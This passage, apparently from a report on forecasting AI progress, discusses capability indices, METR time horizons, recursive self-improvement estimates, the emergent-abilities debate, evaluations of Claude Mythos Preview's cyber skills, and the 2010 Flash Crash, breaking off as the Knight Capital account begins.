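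It is harder to say whether progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues estimated that capability began rising 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. When they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection. To say that progress is speeding up, we need a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of capability, but a scale built from test scores may only put models in the right order. If someone replaced every ECI score with its square, the ranking would stay the same but a straight trend line would curve upwards. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about may not rise linearly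 with the score. The objection is a good reason to distrust claims that progress is speeding up. It weakens much less the finding that a model which ranks high on one test usually ranks high on others, because stretching the scale doesn't change the rankings.

Stockfish could not get an ECI score, because the index requires results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI also warns that a specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

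### Why scores might rise together

Chess engines and weather forecasts both improved between 1990 and 2020, so their yearly results would be strongly correlated, even though no chess engine can forecast the weather. Correlations between benchmark scores are similarly hard to interpret, because newer models tend to be better at everything, whatever the reason.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and says that release dates substantially affect this figure. Some of its data run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and two models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be fairer. Epoch AI also split the pairs by whether both tests were in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and found medians of 0.79 and 0.68. Its summary gives the higher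 figure for pairs in the same category, as one would expect, but its description of the method gives the higher figure for pairs in different categories.

A large share of the models on Hugging Face are also fine-tuned or merged versions of others, and fifty versions of the same model are closer to one observation than to fifty. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed those that looked like near-copies, partly by comparing their names. They got very similar results from larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models. This suggests that obvious copies had little effect on the results, but models with different names may still have learned from much the same text.

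The choice of tests also affects ECI scores. Splitting one benchmark into two halves and entering both gives its subject double weight. Ho and colleagues think their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

Even with perfect data, researchers could not tell from a general factor alone what causes it. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, "deep" and "contingent", in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the deep world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers do all of that work because customers want all the abilities.

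Epoch AI's analysis provides a little evidence for the contingent world. Besides the general component, Epoch AI found a second component of borderline significance, with high weights for tests of computer use and negative weights for video and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer work, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its capability score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted at working out where a photograph was taken, a task on which Google's Gemini models did better than predicted.

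One way to tell the two possibilities apart would be to give models a test unlike anything in their training and check whether the general factor predicts their scores. Outsiders can't easily design such a test because developers don't publish their training data.

Which of these worlds we live in matters for judging danger. In a contingent world, today's models would be like a much larger Gato, with skills that their developers had mostly planned and funded. Such a model could still do harm in many fields, but we would have less reason to expect skills that nobody was looking for.

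### Time horizons in different fields

An index score gives little information about what a model can do. METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, uses a more concrete measure called the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. If a model succeeds at 90% of the tasks that take a professional five minutes, half of those that take an hour and 10% of those that take a day, its 50% time horizon is one hour. The model may take much more or much less than an hour to do the hour-long tasks.

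METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the original set of software and research tasks, which took people between one second and 16 hours. On these tasks, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. After revising the tasks, METR (2026) again found a doubling time of about seven months (196 days) for the whole period, though it reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. ECI implies a similar recent pace. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

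A long horizon for software doesn't guarantee a long one elsewhere. METR therefore compared its tasks with benchmarks from other fields for which it had some data on human performance. In early results, models' horizons for competition mathematics, science questions and video understanding were roughly similar to their horizon for software, but their horizon for operating a computer through its ordinary screen and menus was about 100 times shorter. In an earlier comparison by Epoch AI, people took a median of 112 seconds over such computer tasks and got about 73% of them right, while the best systems got a little over 40%. However, models could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

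METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends across fields, from different starting points. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. This fits a general factor combined with uneven skills, since every field can improve at a similar rate while some remain far behind.

The task set has limits even for software. METR compares models with someone new to the job, such as an outside contractor, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee who knows the project does in a day. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that level in spring 2026.

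### Help in building the next system

Chess engines have helped a little in building other chess engines, as Lc0 did with Stockfish 19, but they can help only by evaluating chess positions. A language model that writes code and reads research papers can help with most of the steps in building its successor. If it speeds up that work, improving today's model also makes later improvements come sooner.

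*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects what the laboratories have reported. Anthropic says that each of its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and it reports in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that staff felt roughly four times as productive. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In METR's survey, technical workers estimated their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

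These figures come from the companies themselves or from workers' impressions, and none of them measures research progress directly. The amount of code written is a particularly poor substitute. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer the speed-up in research from Anthropic's code figure, and a commenter on the post explained the problem. Suppose engineers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needs both. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code must mean that AI also speeds up the other work, or that engineers now write a lot of code they would not have bothered with before.

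Staff surveys can also be unreliable, and their errors can understate a danger as easily as exaggerate it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case about the risk from automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them. It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it can do all of it.

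Even a large speed-up does not necessarily sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would show *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that it would keep accelerating without growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They consider a loop in which a better model makes research more productive, the research produces more efficient algorithms, and those algorithms produce a better model. They estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points, and that 1% more research effort eventually raises efficiency by about 1%.

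Suppose a new model scores one ECI point higher, and this makes AI research 15% more productive. Algorithms then become about 15% more efficient, which adds 15 × 0.065, or roughly one more point. So 15% is the threshold at which each point leads to another. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real figure at about 9%. At that rate, one point leads to about 0.6 of a point, which leads to about 0.3, and so on. These further gains shrink toward zero and total about 1.4 points.

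The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it has the same weaknesses as those reports, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because they assume that research effort triples each year. If the rapid growth in AI coding means that effort is growing faster than that, each unit of effort is achieving less and the threshold would be higher. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

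The loop also depends on only some of a model's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might become extremely good at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster, while improving much more slowly at everything else. Progress on one part of the work can also reach a limit. If a piece of software already runs at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency, neither a human nor an AI can more than double its speed. A self-sustaining acceleration in AI research could therefore be narrow or brief.

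Such a loop would be hard to detect from a graph of capability scores. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. The number compares the strength of the loop with the growing difficulty of further progress, and when it is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of AI models to the next. In the paper's model, the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while it is still below 1, for instance because companies are buying more computers. The steep rise in ECI since 2024 is therefore not evidence of a self-sustaining loop, and a steady line would not rule one out.

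An outside assessment from November 2026 was less reassuring than the 9% estimate. According to a summary by Globaia, METR examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic and saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR considered the risk of even faster acceleration significant, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. The assessment was a subjective judgement about one company, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

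## Tests of whether new abilities can be forecast

A rising capability index is a good reason to expect the next general-purpose model to be better than the last, but nobody can tell from it which new abilities the model will have. Researchers have tested how well such abilities can be predicted. They trained small models, used them to forecast the scores of larger ones, and compared the forecasts with the actual scores.

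### Smooth error and uneven scores

In the first stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of one. Its error on each prediction, called the *loss*, is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 50% and 0.11 when p is 90%. Developers average the loss over a very large amount of text.

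This average falls so regularly as models grow that researchers describe it with a formula, called a *scaling law*. The most widely used form is

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is how many adjustable numbers the model has, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because no one can guess every next word. If the exponent a is 0.3, a model with ten times as many adjustable numbers has half as much error from the second term. As Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, point out, such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of more than ten million.

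The regularity appears only if researchers train the small models well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million adjustable numbers under many combinations of training settings. They got an accurate law from 256 combinations at each size but could see none with 4 or 16. Good settings are rarer for small models. At the smallest size, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million adjustable numbers. Some progress may therefore look erratic because the small models were badly tuned.

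Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss only tells us how well the model will predict text in general. To know whether it will be able to add three-digit numbers or break into a computer, we need a forecast for that specific task.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extending the trend in the smaller models would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of short sums, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, but the 13-billion-parameter model did much better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while some trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

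Test scores that stay flat as models grow can be misleading. The Word in Context test, for example, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when shown a single example, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design and about eight times as much training computation.

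In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the sudden jumps in language models' abilities came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its chance of success on each step is p, independent of the others. Its chance of completing the task is then p¹⁰.

| Loss per step | Success on one step | Success on all ten |
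|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.11 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

From the top row to the bottom, the success rate on one step rises by 19 percentage points, while success on the whole task rises by 79. When the success rate per step is low, improving it barely changes the number of completed tasks. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test of a hundred such tasks. At 70% per step, it would still complete fewer than 3% of them. A graph of completed tasks alone would show a long flat line and then a steep climb.

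Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation by asking models from the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under the usual rule, which gives zero to an answer with any wrong digit, the larger models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. When the researchers counted wrong digits in the same answers, the improvement was smooth. They also asked many more questions under the usual rule and found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

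"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined claims of emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the claims relied on one of two scoring rules, which required either an exact match with the correct answer or the right choice from a list, and gave no credit for coming close. BIG-Bench also offers many chances to find a jump in performance by accident, since its 220 tests, 40 scoring rules and 10 families of models make 88,000 combinations.

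Schaeffer and colleagues gave the most direct demonstration by deliberately making an ability seem to appear suddenly. They trained simple networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the networks appeared to gain the ability all at once.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier. They showed that on six of their tasks, the loss was already improving while the scores were still near chance. They thought strict scoring explained only part of the effect, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to produce a long answer without a mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, since a model gets credit only when it gives the correct answer a higher probability than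 every other option.

The ten-step calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. A model might misunderstand the instructions for one task in five and get every step of those tasks wrong, but make no other mistakes. It would then get 80% of the steps right and complete 80% of the tasks, instead of the 11% expected if errors were independent. A forecaster therefore has to know how a model's errors cluster as well as how common they are.

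The 2023 paper said that some earlier claims of emergence appeared to be mirages, and that nothing in it showed that language models cannot have emergent abilities. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, went further and presented the result as a reason to stop worrying about unpredictable models.

### Jumps that remain under other scoring rules

Later experiments found sudden changes that remain under gentler scoring rules. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two multiple-choice exams in three ways, two of which give credit for partial confidence in the right answer. All three scores began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes in several continuous measures at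 once, including word length and vocabulary.

Chance can decide whether a particular model makes such a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting points and the random order of their training examples. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on numbers with 40.

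Zhao and colleagues found that at many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that could handle the longer numbers and those that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size might see a smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on luck. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the strict score with a continuous measure of error.

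The researchers found much the same when they partly reset a language model and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. One group of copies scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the required form, while the rest did at least as well as guessing. With a model three times larger, all 80 copies did around as well as guessing or better.

The finding matters because a developer normally trains its largest model only once. Suppose a model of a certain size has a 40% chance of learning some skill. Even a forecaster who knew that probability exactly would predict that the model will not learn the skill, and would be wrong 40% of the time. Nobody has tested whether the largest models vary this much, since training even a few of them from scratch would be extremely expensive.

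Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the wrong answers. For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 40% and the most tempting wrong one 30%, so it answers correctly. A larger model might give the right answer 45% and the same wrong one 50%, so it answers incorrectly even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the smaller model did.

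Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how closely scores followed training computation in five families of models. On one science exam, the log probability of the right answer rose closely in line with computation for about 90% of the questions. This fell to about 40% when they compared the right answer only with the other options, and fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong. A score that gave credit for partial confidence did not restore the relationship.

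The change of scoring rule explains many of the sharp curves, but the improvements can still surprise people in practice because they use systems for whole tasks. A payroll program that completes nine of its ten steps does not pay anyone, and an intruder who fails at the last step does not get the bank's records. If a model goes from completing 11% of such tasks to 60%, its users and victims will notice a large change, even though someone measuring single steps would have expected it.

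Forecasting an ability from single steps also requires someone to have thought of the task, divided it into steps, and tested earlier models on them. But as Wei and colleagues point out, developers do not explicitly train models on the tasks that users give them in prompts, and probably do not know all such tasks a model can perform.

### How far ahead researchers can predict scores

The dispute over scoring rules did not settle how often forecasts work in practice. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a simple function of the loss. It did for 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend, or was too noisy to extrapolate.

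Small changes in method could alter the pattern. On a test of common sense, performance went up and down in one research group's experiments and improved steadily in another's, although the groups trained on some of the same text. One group's version of the test offered fewer answers to choose from. Lourie, Hu and Cho attribute the unreliability to current practice, which better techniques might improve, and warn that the two sets of experiments could share biases they missed.

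A group at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from C, the amount of computation used in training. Their formula is

−log(accuracy) = A/Cᵃ

with A and a estimated separately for each benchmark. For example, if a model scores 50% and a is 0.3, ten times as much computation should give a score of about 71%. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero.

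Researchers trained 130 models, fitted a formula to those trained with less computation, and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. On 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming, the predictions were wrong by an average of 2 percentage points. The largest average error on any benchmark was 5.6 points, for school mathematics problems.

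Both results can be right. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe constant and extended their curves only a short distance. They also fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their method can therefore predict how an ability will grow once it has appeared, but not when scores will first rise above chance, which was the surprise in Wei's examples.

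Forecasts also tend to be less accurate when the target model uses far more computation than the models they are based on. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts of how often a model would solve a problem were useful if the largest model behind them had at least about a hundredth of the target's computation, but errors grew when it had less. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI was nevertheless able to predict GPT-4's average result on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of its computation, although performance on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

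Forecasts can be more accurate without a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve, and it also worked on tasks and model families it had not been trained on. But someone must still choose the task to forecast and supply earlier scores on it.

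A model's average score across many tasks is easier to predict than its score on a single task, because early gains on some tasks offset delays on others. A developer may therefore forecast a new model's average score to within a few points and still be wrong about several individual skills. Individual skills can matter more for safety than the average, since one dangerous skill may be enough to do serious harm.

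These forecasts also deal almost entirely with the first stage of training. The reinforcement learning that follows can improve some skills much more than others. An outsider who knew how much computation the first stage used would still not know which skills the developer chose to train later.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and software developers so that they could repair their systems before other models caught up.

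Finding a weakness in a program (*vulnerability discovery*) is a different skill from turning a known weakness into a working attack (*exploit development*), and the evidence about the two differs. Most earlier models were much better at discovery. Anthropic wrote in March that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them. In internal tests, that model almost never produced a working attack by itself.

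Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported Anthropic's own results in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published separate results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on weaknesses in the Firefox browser (Anthropic) | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
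| Programs fully taken over in a test on open-source software (Anthropic) | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in a simulated 32-step network attack (AISI) | 16 | 22 |
| Complete runs of the same attack (AISI) | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The last two rows come from the same runs. Mythos Preview completed moderately more steps than Opus 4.6, but it was also the first model to complete a whole attack. The ten-step example leads us to expect this kind of difference, though real steps are not equally hard and a model can get stuck on one of them.

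Anthropic's test on open-source software shows the same contrast. It graded each crash the model caused on a five-point scale, from a minor failure to full control of the program. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the lowest two grades, at least twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also caused ten in the top grade, where Opus 4.6 had caused none. Someone tracking only the lower grades would have seen improvement but might not have expected any result in the top grade.

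Outsiders can't check much of Anthropic's account. When it published, software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the weaknesses the model had found, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. It did have security contractors review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of them the contractors gave the weakness the same severity rating as the model. Anthropic also says some of its engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

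AISI's tests of Mythos Preview are valuable because Anthropic did not run them. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. But when AISI tested the model on a simulated network, it gave the model access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

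### How far ahead of the trend was it?

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview with earlier progress. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them about developing exploits, using the same method as its general capabilities index. In April, Mythos Preview reached a level that the trend since early 2025 would have reached about seven months later, around November (90% interval of 3 to 13 months).

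OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, but Epoch AI found that they often relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks where both models already scored near the maximum.

Epoch AI was much less sure about vulnerability discovery. After the release, the number of serious weaknesses that 21 organisations recorded in their software was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could be due to a better model or to the money available for the search, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with the same budget.

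The result for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports this doubt. Curl is among the most heavily examined programs in the world, and its developers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools. However, this is only one program, and any new tool will find little in a program that has been checked so thoroughly. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in this area was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which weaknesses were serious.

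Another test of forecasting comes from AISI, which tracks models' time horizons on security tasks at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which means growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

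AISI did not offer these curves as predictions, and says it can't yet tell whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the model's true time horizon could be well beyond what the tests can measure.

Small updates can also improve a model's abilities. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. Anyone who waited for the next named model to retest would have missed this improvement.

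The growth of these skills was therefore partly predictable. By early 2026, anyone following the measurements could have predicted that models would soon be able to carry out longer attacks. The timing was harder to predict, and an error of seven months is serious for a defender who planned to finish repairs by November. The trends were visible only because AISI had been testing models for security skills since 2023. If another dangerous skill grew just as steadily and nobody tested for it, its first successful use might come without warning.

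### Where the skill came from

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have" its security skills. They attribute these skills to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, and say that the same improvements make a model better at both fixing and exploiting security flaws.

If this account is right, the model is a strong example of a general system acquiring a dangerous skill that its developer did not set out to give it. The account is plausible because ordinary programming includes working out how a program can fail. AISI also notes that its February estimate for security tasks was close to the rate at which models were improving at software work in general, where METR's data imply a doubling every 4.2 months.

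A rival explanation is that Anthropic improved the skill directly with reinforcement learning, though no inside information supports this so far. Security suits this kind of training because a computer can usually check whether an attack worked and reward success automatically, and there is a vast amount of free software to practise on. Anthropic already had the equipment for training models to write code, and it could have turned its tests of their security skills into exercises.

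The pattern of improvement gives some support to the rival explanation. More computation in the first stage of training usually brings modest gains across many skills, while targeted practice can produce a very large gain in one. Carlini and colleagues say that the model performs strongly overall but stands out in security.

However, a large gain in one skill is weaker evidence of special practice than it looks. A modest general improvement could raise the success rate on each step of an attack by a few percentage points, and the number of completed attacks would then rise sharply. The progress of GPT-5.5 doesn't settle the matter either. Two companies might have pulled ahead of the trend in the same spring because their models had improved in general, or because both had begun training on security tasks.

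The dispute may partly be about the word "explicitly". A developer could reward a model for finding and repairing weaknesses, or for proving that a suspected weakness was real, and truthfully say it had never set out to train an attacker. Many of the habits the model learned would also be useful for an attack. Anthropic's statement would then be accurate, but the skill would be much less surprising than the statement makes it seem.

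Anthropic could do the most to settle the question by publishing a list of the kinds of tasks it used in training, with the number that involved security and what each one rewarded. An outside auditor could check the list against the training records without revealing the tasks themselves.

Testing versions of the model saved during training would also help. If the model was already good at developing exploits before it trained on any security tasks, those tasks could not have created the ability. If the ability rose sharply during those tasks while general programming ability hardly changed, targeted training would be the better explanation. AISI has already tested two versions of Mythos Preview, so this would mostly require access to earlier ones.

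The strongest evidence would come from training two copies of a model identically, except that one does no security tasks. Researchers could try this on a smaller model, though Zhao's results suggest that they should repeat it several times to allow for chance. Showing that security practice can turn some other model into a skilled attacker would be less informative, because it would prove that the method works but not that Anthropic used it.

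If dangerous skills arise from general improvement, developers have to test for skills they never tried to produce, and a promise not to train on attacks offers little protection. If the skills come from targeted practice, someone who knows the training plan can anticipate many of them, though outsiders would still be surprised if the plan were secret. Other developers could also probably reproduce the skills sooner, because they would need suitable exercises more than a larger model.

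Developers of a chess engine face a much simpler forecast. Recent major versions of Stockfish have each gained roughly 30 Elo points, so it is reasonable to guess that the next will too. That guess could be badly wrong if a new method added 150 points or if progress stopped. The developers would then have to revise their estimate of the engine's chess strength, but they would have no reason to check whether it had also learned to attack a computer network.

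## Incident reports from trading software and general-purpose agents

Regulators, companies and outside investigators have published detailed accounts of what particular systems did when something went wrong. Two of the fullest accounts of trading software concern the crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, and the loss that nearly bankrupted the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. The fullest accounts of general-purpose agents date from the summer of 2026.

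Four questions are useful for every incident: what could the system act on, did the harm stay within that domain, would a more capable system have done more harm, and what stopped the harm? Counting incidents is less informative, because nobody has a reliable count of the trading days and agent runs that passed without trouble, and investigators write long reports mostly about spectacular failures.

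### The Flash Crash

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures markets and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees share trading. Their staffs reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010). Prices were already unusually volatile that afternoon, and traders were placing fewer orders than normal.

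At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Daly's *The Telltale Trade* names the seller as Waddell & Reed and calls its program an "unsophisticated volume-driven algorithm". Each minute, the program tried to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of those traded across the whole market in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast the sale was going.

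Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, so a rule like this normally keeps a large seller from swamping the market. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then resell contracts to one another until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although no new investor has arrived to hold them. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post from the day after the regulators' report, attributes the crash to this loop.

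The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or nearly 2,700 a minute. If it was meeting its target of 9% of market volume, the whole market was trading about 30,000 contracts a minute.

The full order of 75,000 contracts was far more than the market's middlemen were willing to hold, though it was only about 3% of the volume traded on a normal day that week. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) covers every E-mini trade over four days, made by more than 15,000 accounts. It classes the 16 most active middlemen as high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200 accounts, as market makers. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought.

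Traders active in both markets spread the fall from futures to shares by buying the E-mini when it became cheap compared with the shares in the index, and selling those shares. Their buying supported the E-mini's price, but by 2:45:28 its remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds, and prices steadied soon after trading resumed.

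The pause covered only the E-mini, and many shares and funds kept falling. Some investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level, but there were now few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its price before the fall, and most shares had recovered too.

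The harm therefore spread from one market to another, but only through orders and prices. A more skilful selling program would probably have done less harm. A program that tracked the price would have slowed down when buyers disappeared, as a human broker might have.

### The dispute over the cause

Investigators still disagree about how much the big sale mattered. Chilton said in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* that no single factor was responsible, and he asked for "deep breath mechanisms" that would briefly halt trading when prices swung too far.

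High-frequency traders were obvious suspects in the 2010 Flash Crash because their programs were the fastest in the market and accounted for about a third of its volume. Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether these programs had behaved differently during the crash by measuring, second by second, how their holdings moved with prices. The relationship was the same as on the previous three days for high-frequency traders, but it changed for market makers.

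Fast programs can still make a crash worse by trading as they always do. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and prices dropped further. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. In the 2017 version, they drew no causal conclusion from the statistics, because holdings and prices affect each other.

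Kirilenko and colleagues also list several rival accounts. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund's program never placed orders that would trade at once. If so, its orders only waited for buyers, and the program is a less likely cause. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the same program's orders were market orders, which do trade at once. They suspect that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index broke down. Easley and colleagues found signs of trouble hours earlier, in a measure of how likely market makers are to be trading against better-informed traders.

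In 2015 US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the crash by using a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to this kind of manipulation the next year, but the plea did not establish how much his orders moved the market that afternoon.

These accounts differ on which orders mattered most, but none depends on a program having acquired an ability its owner did not know about. The only capability that may have made the crash worse was speed.

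### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an error in its software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) traces the error step by step.

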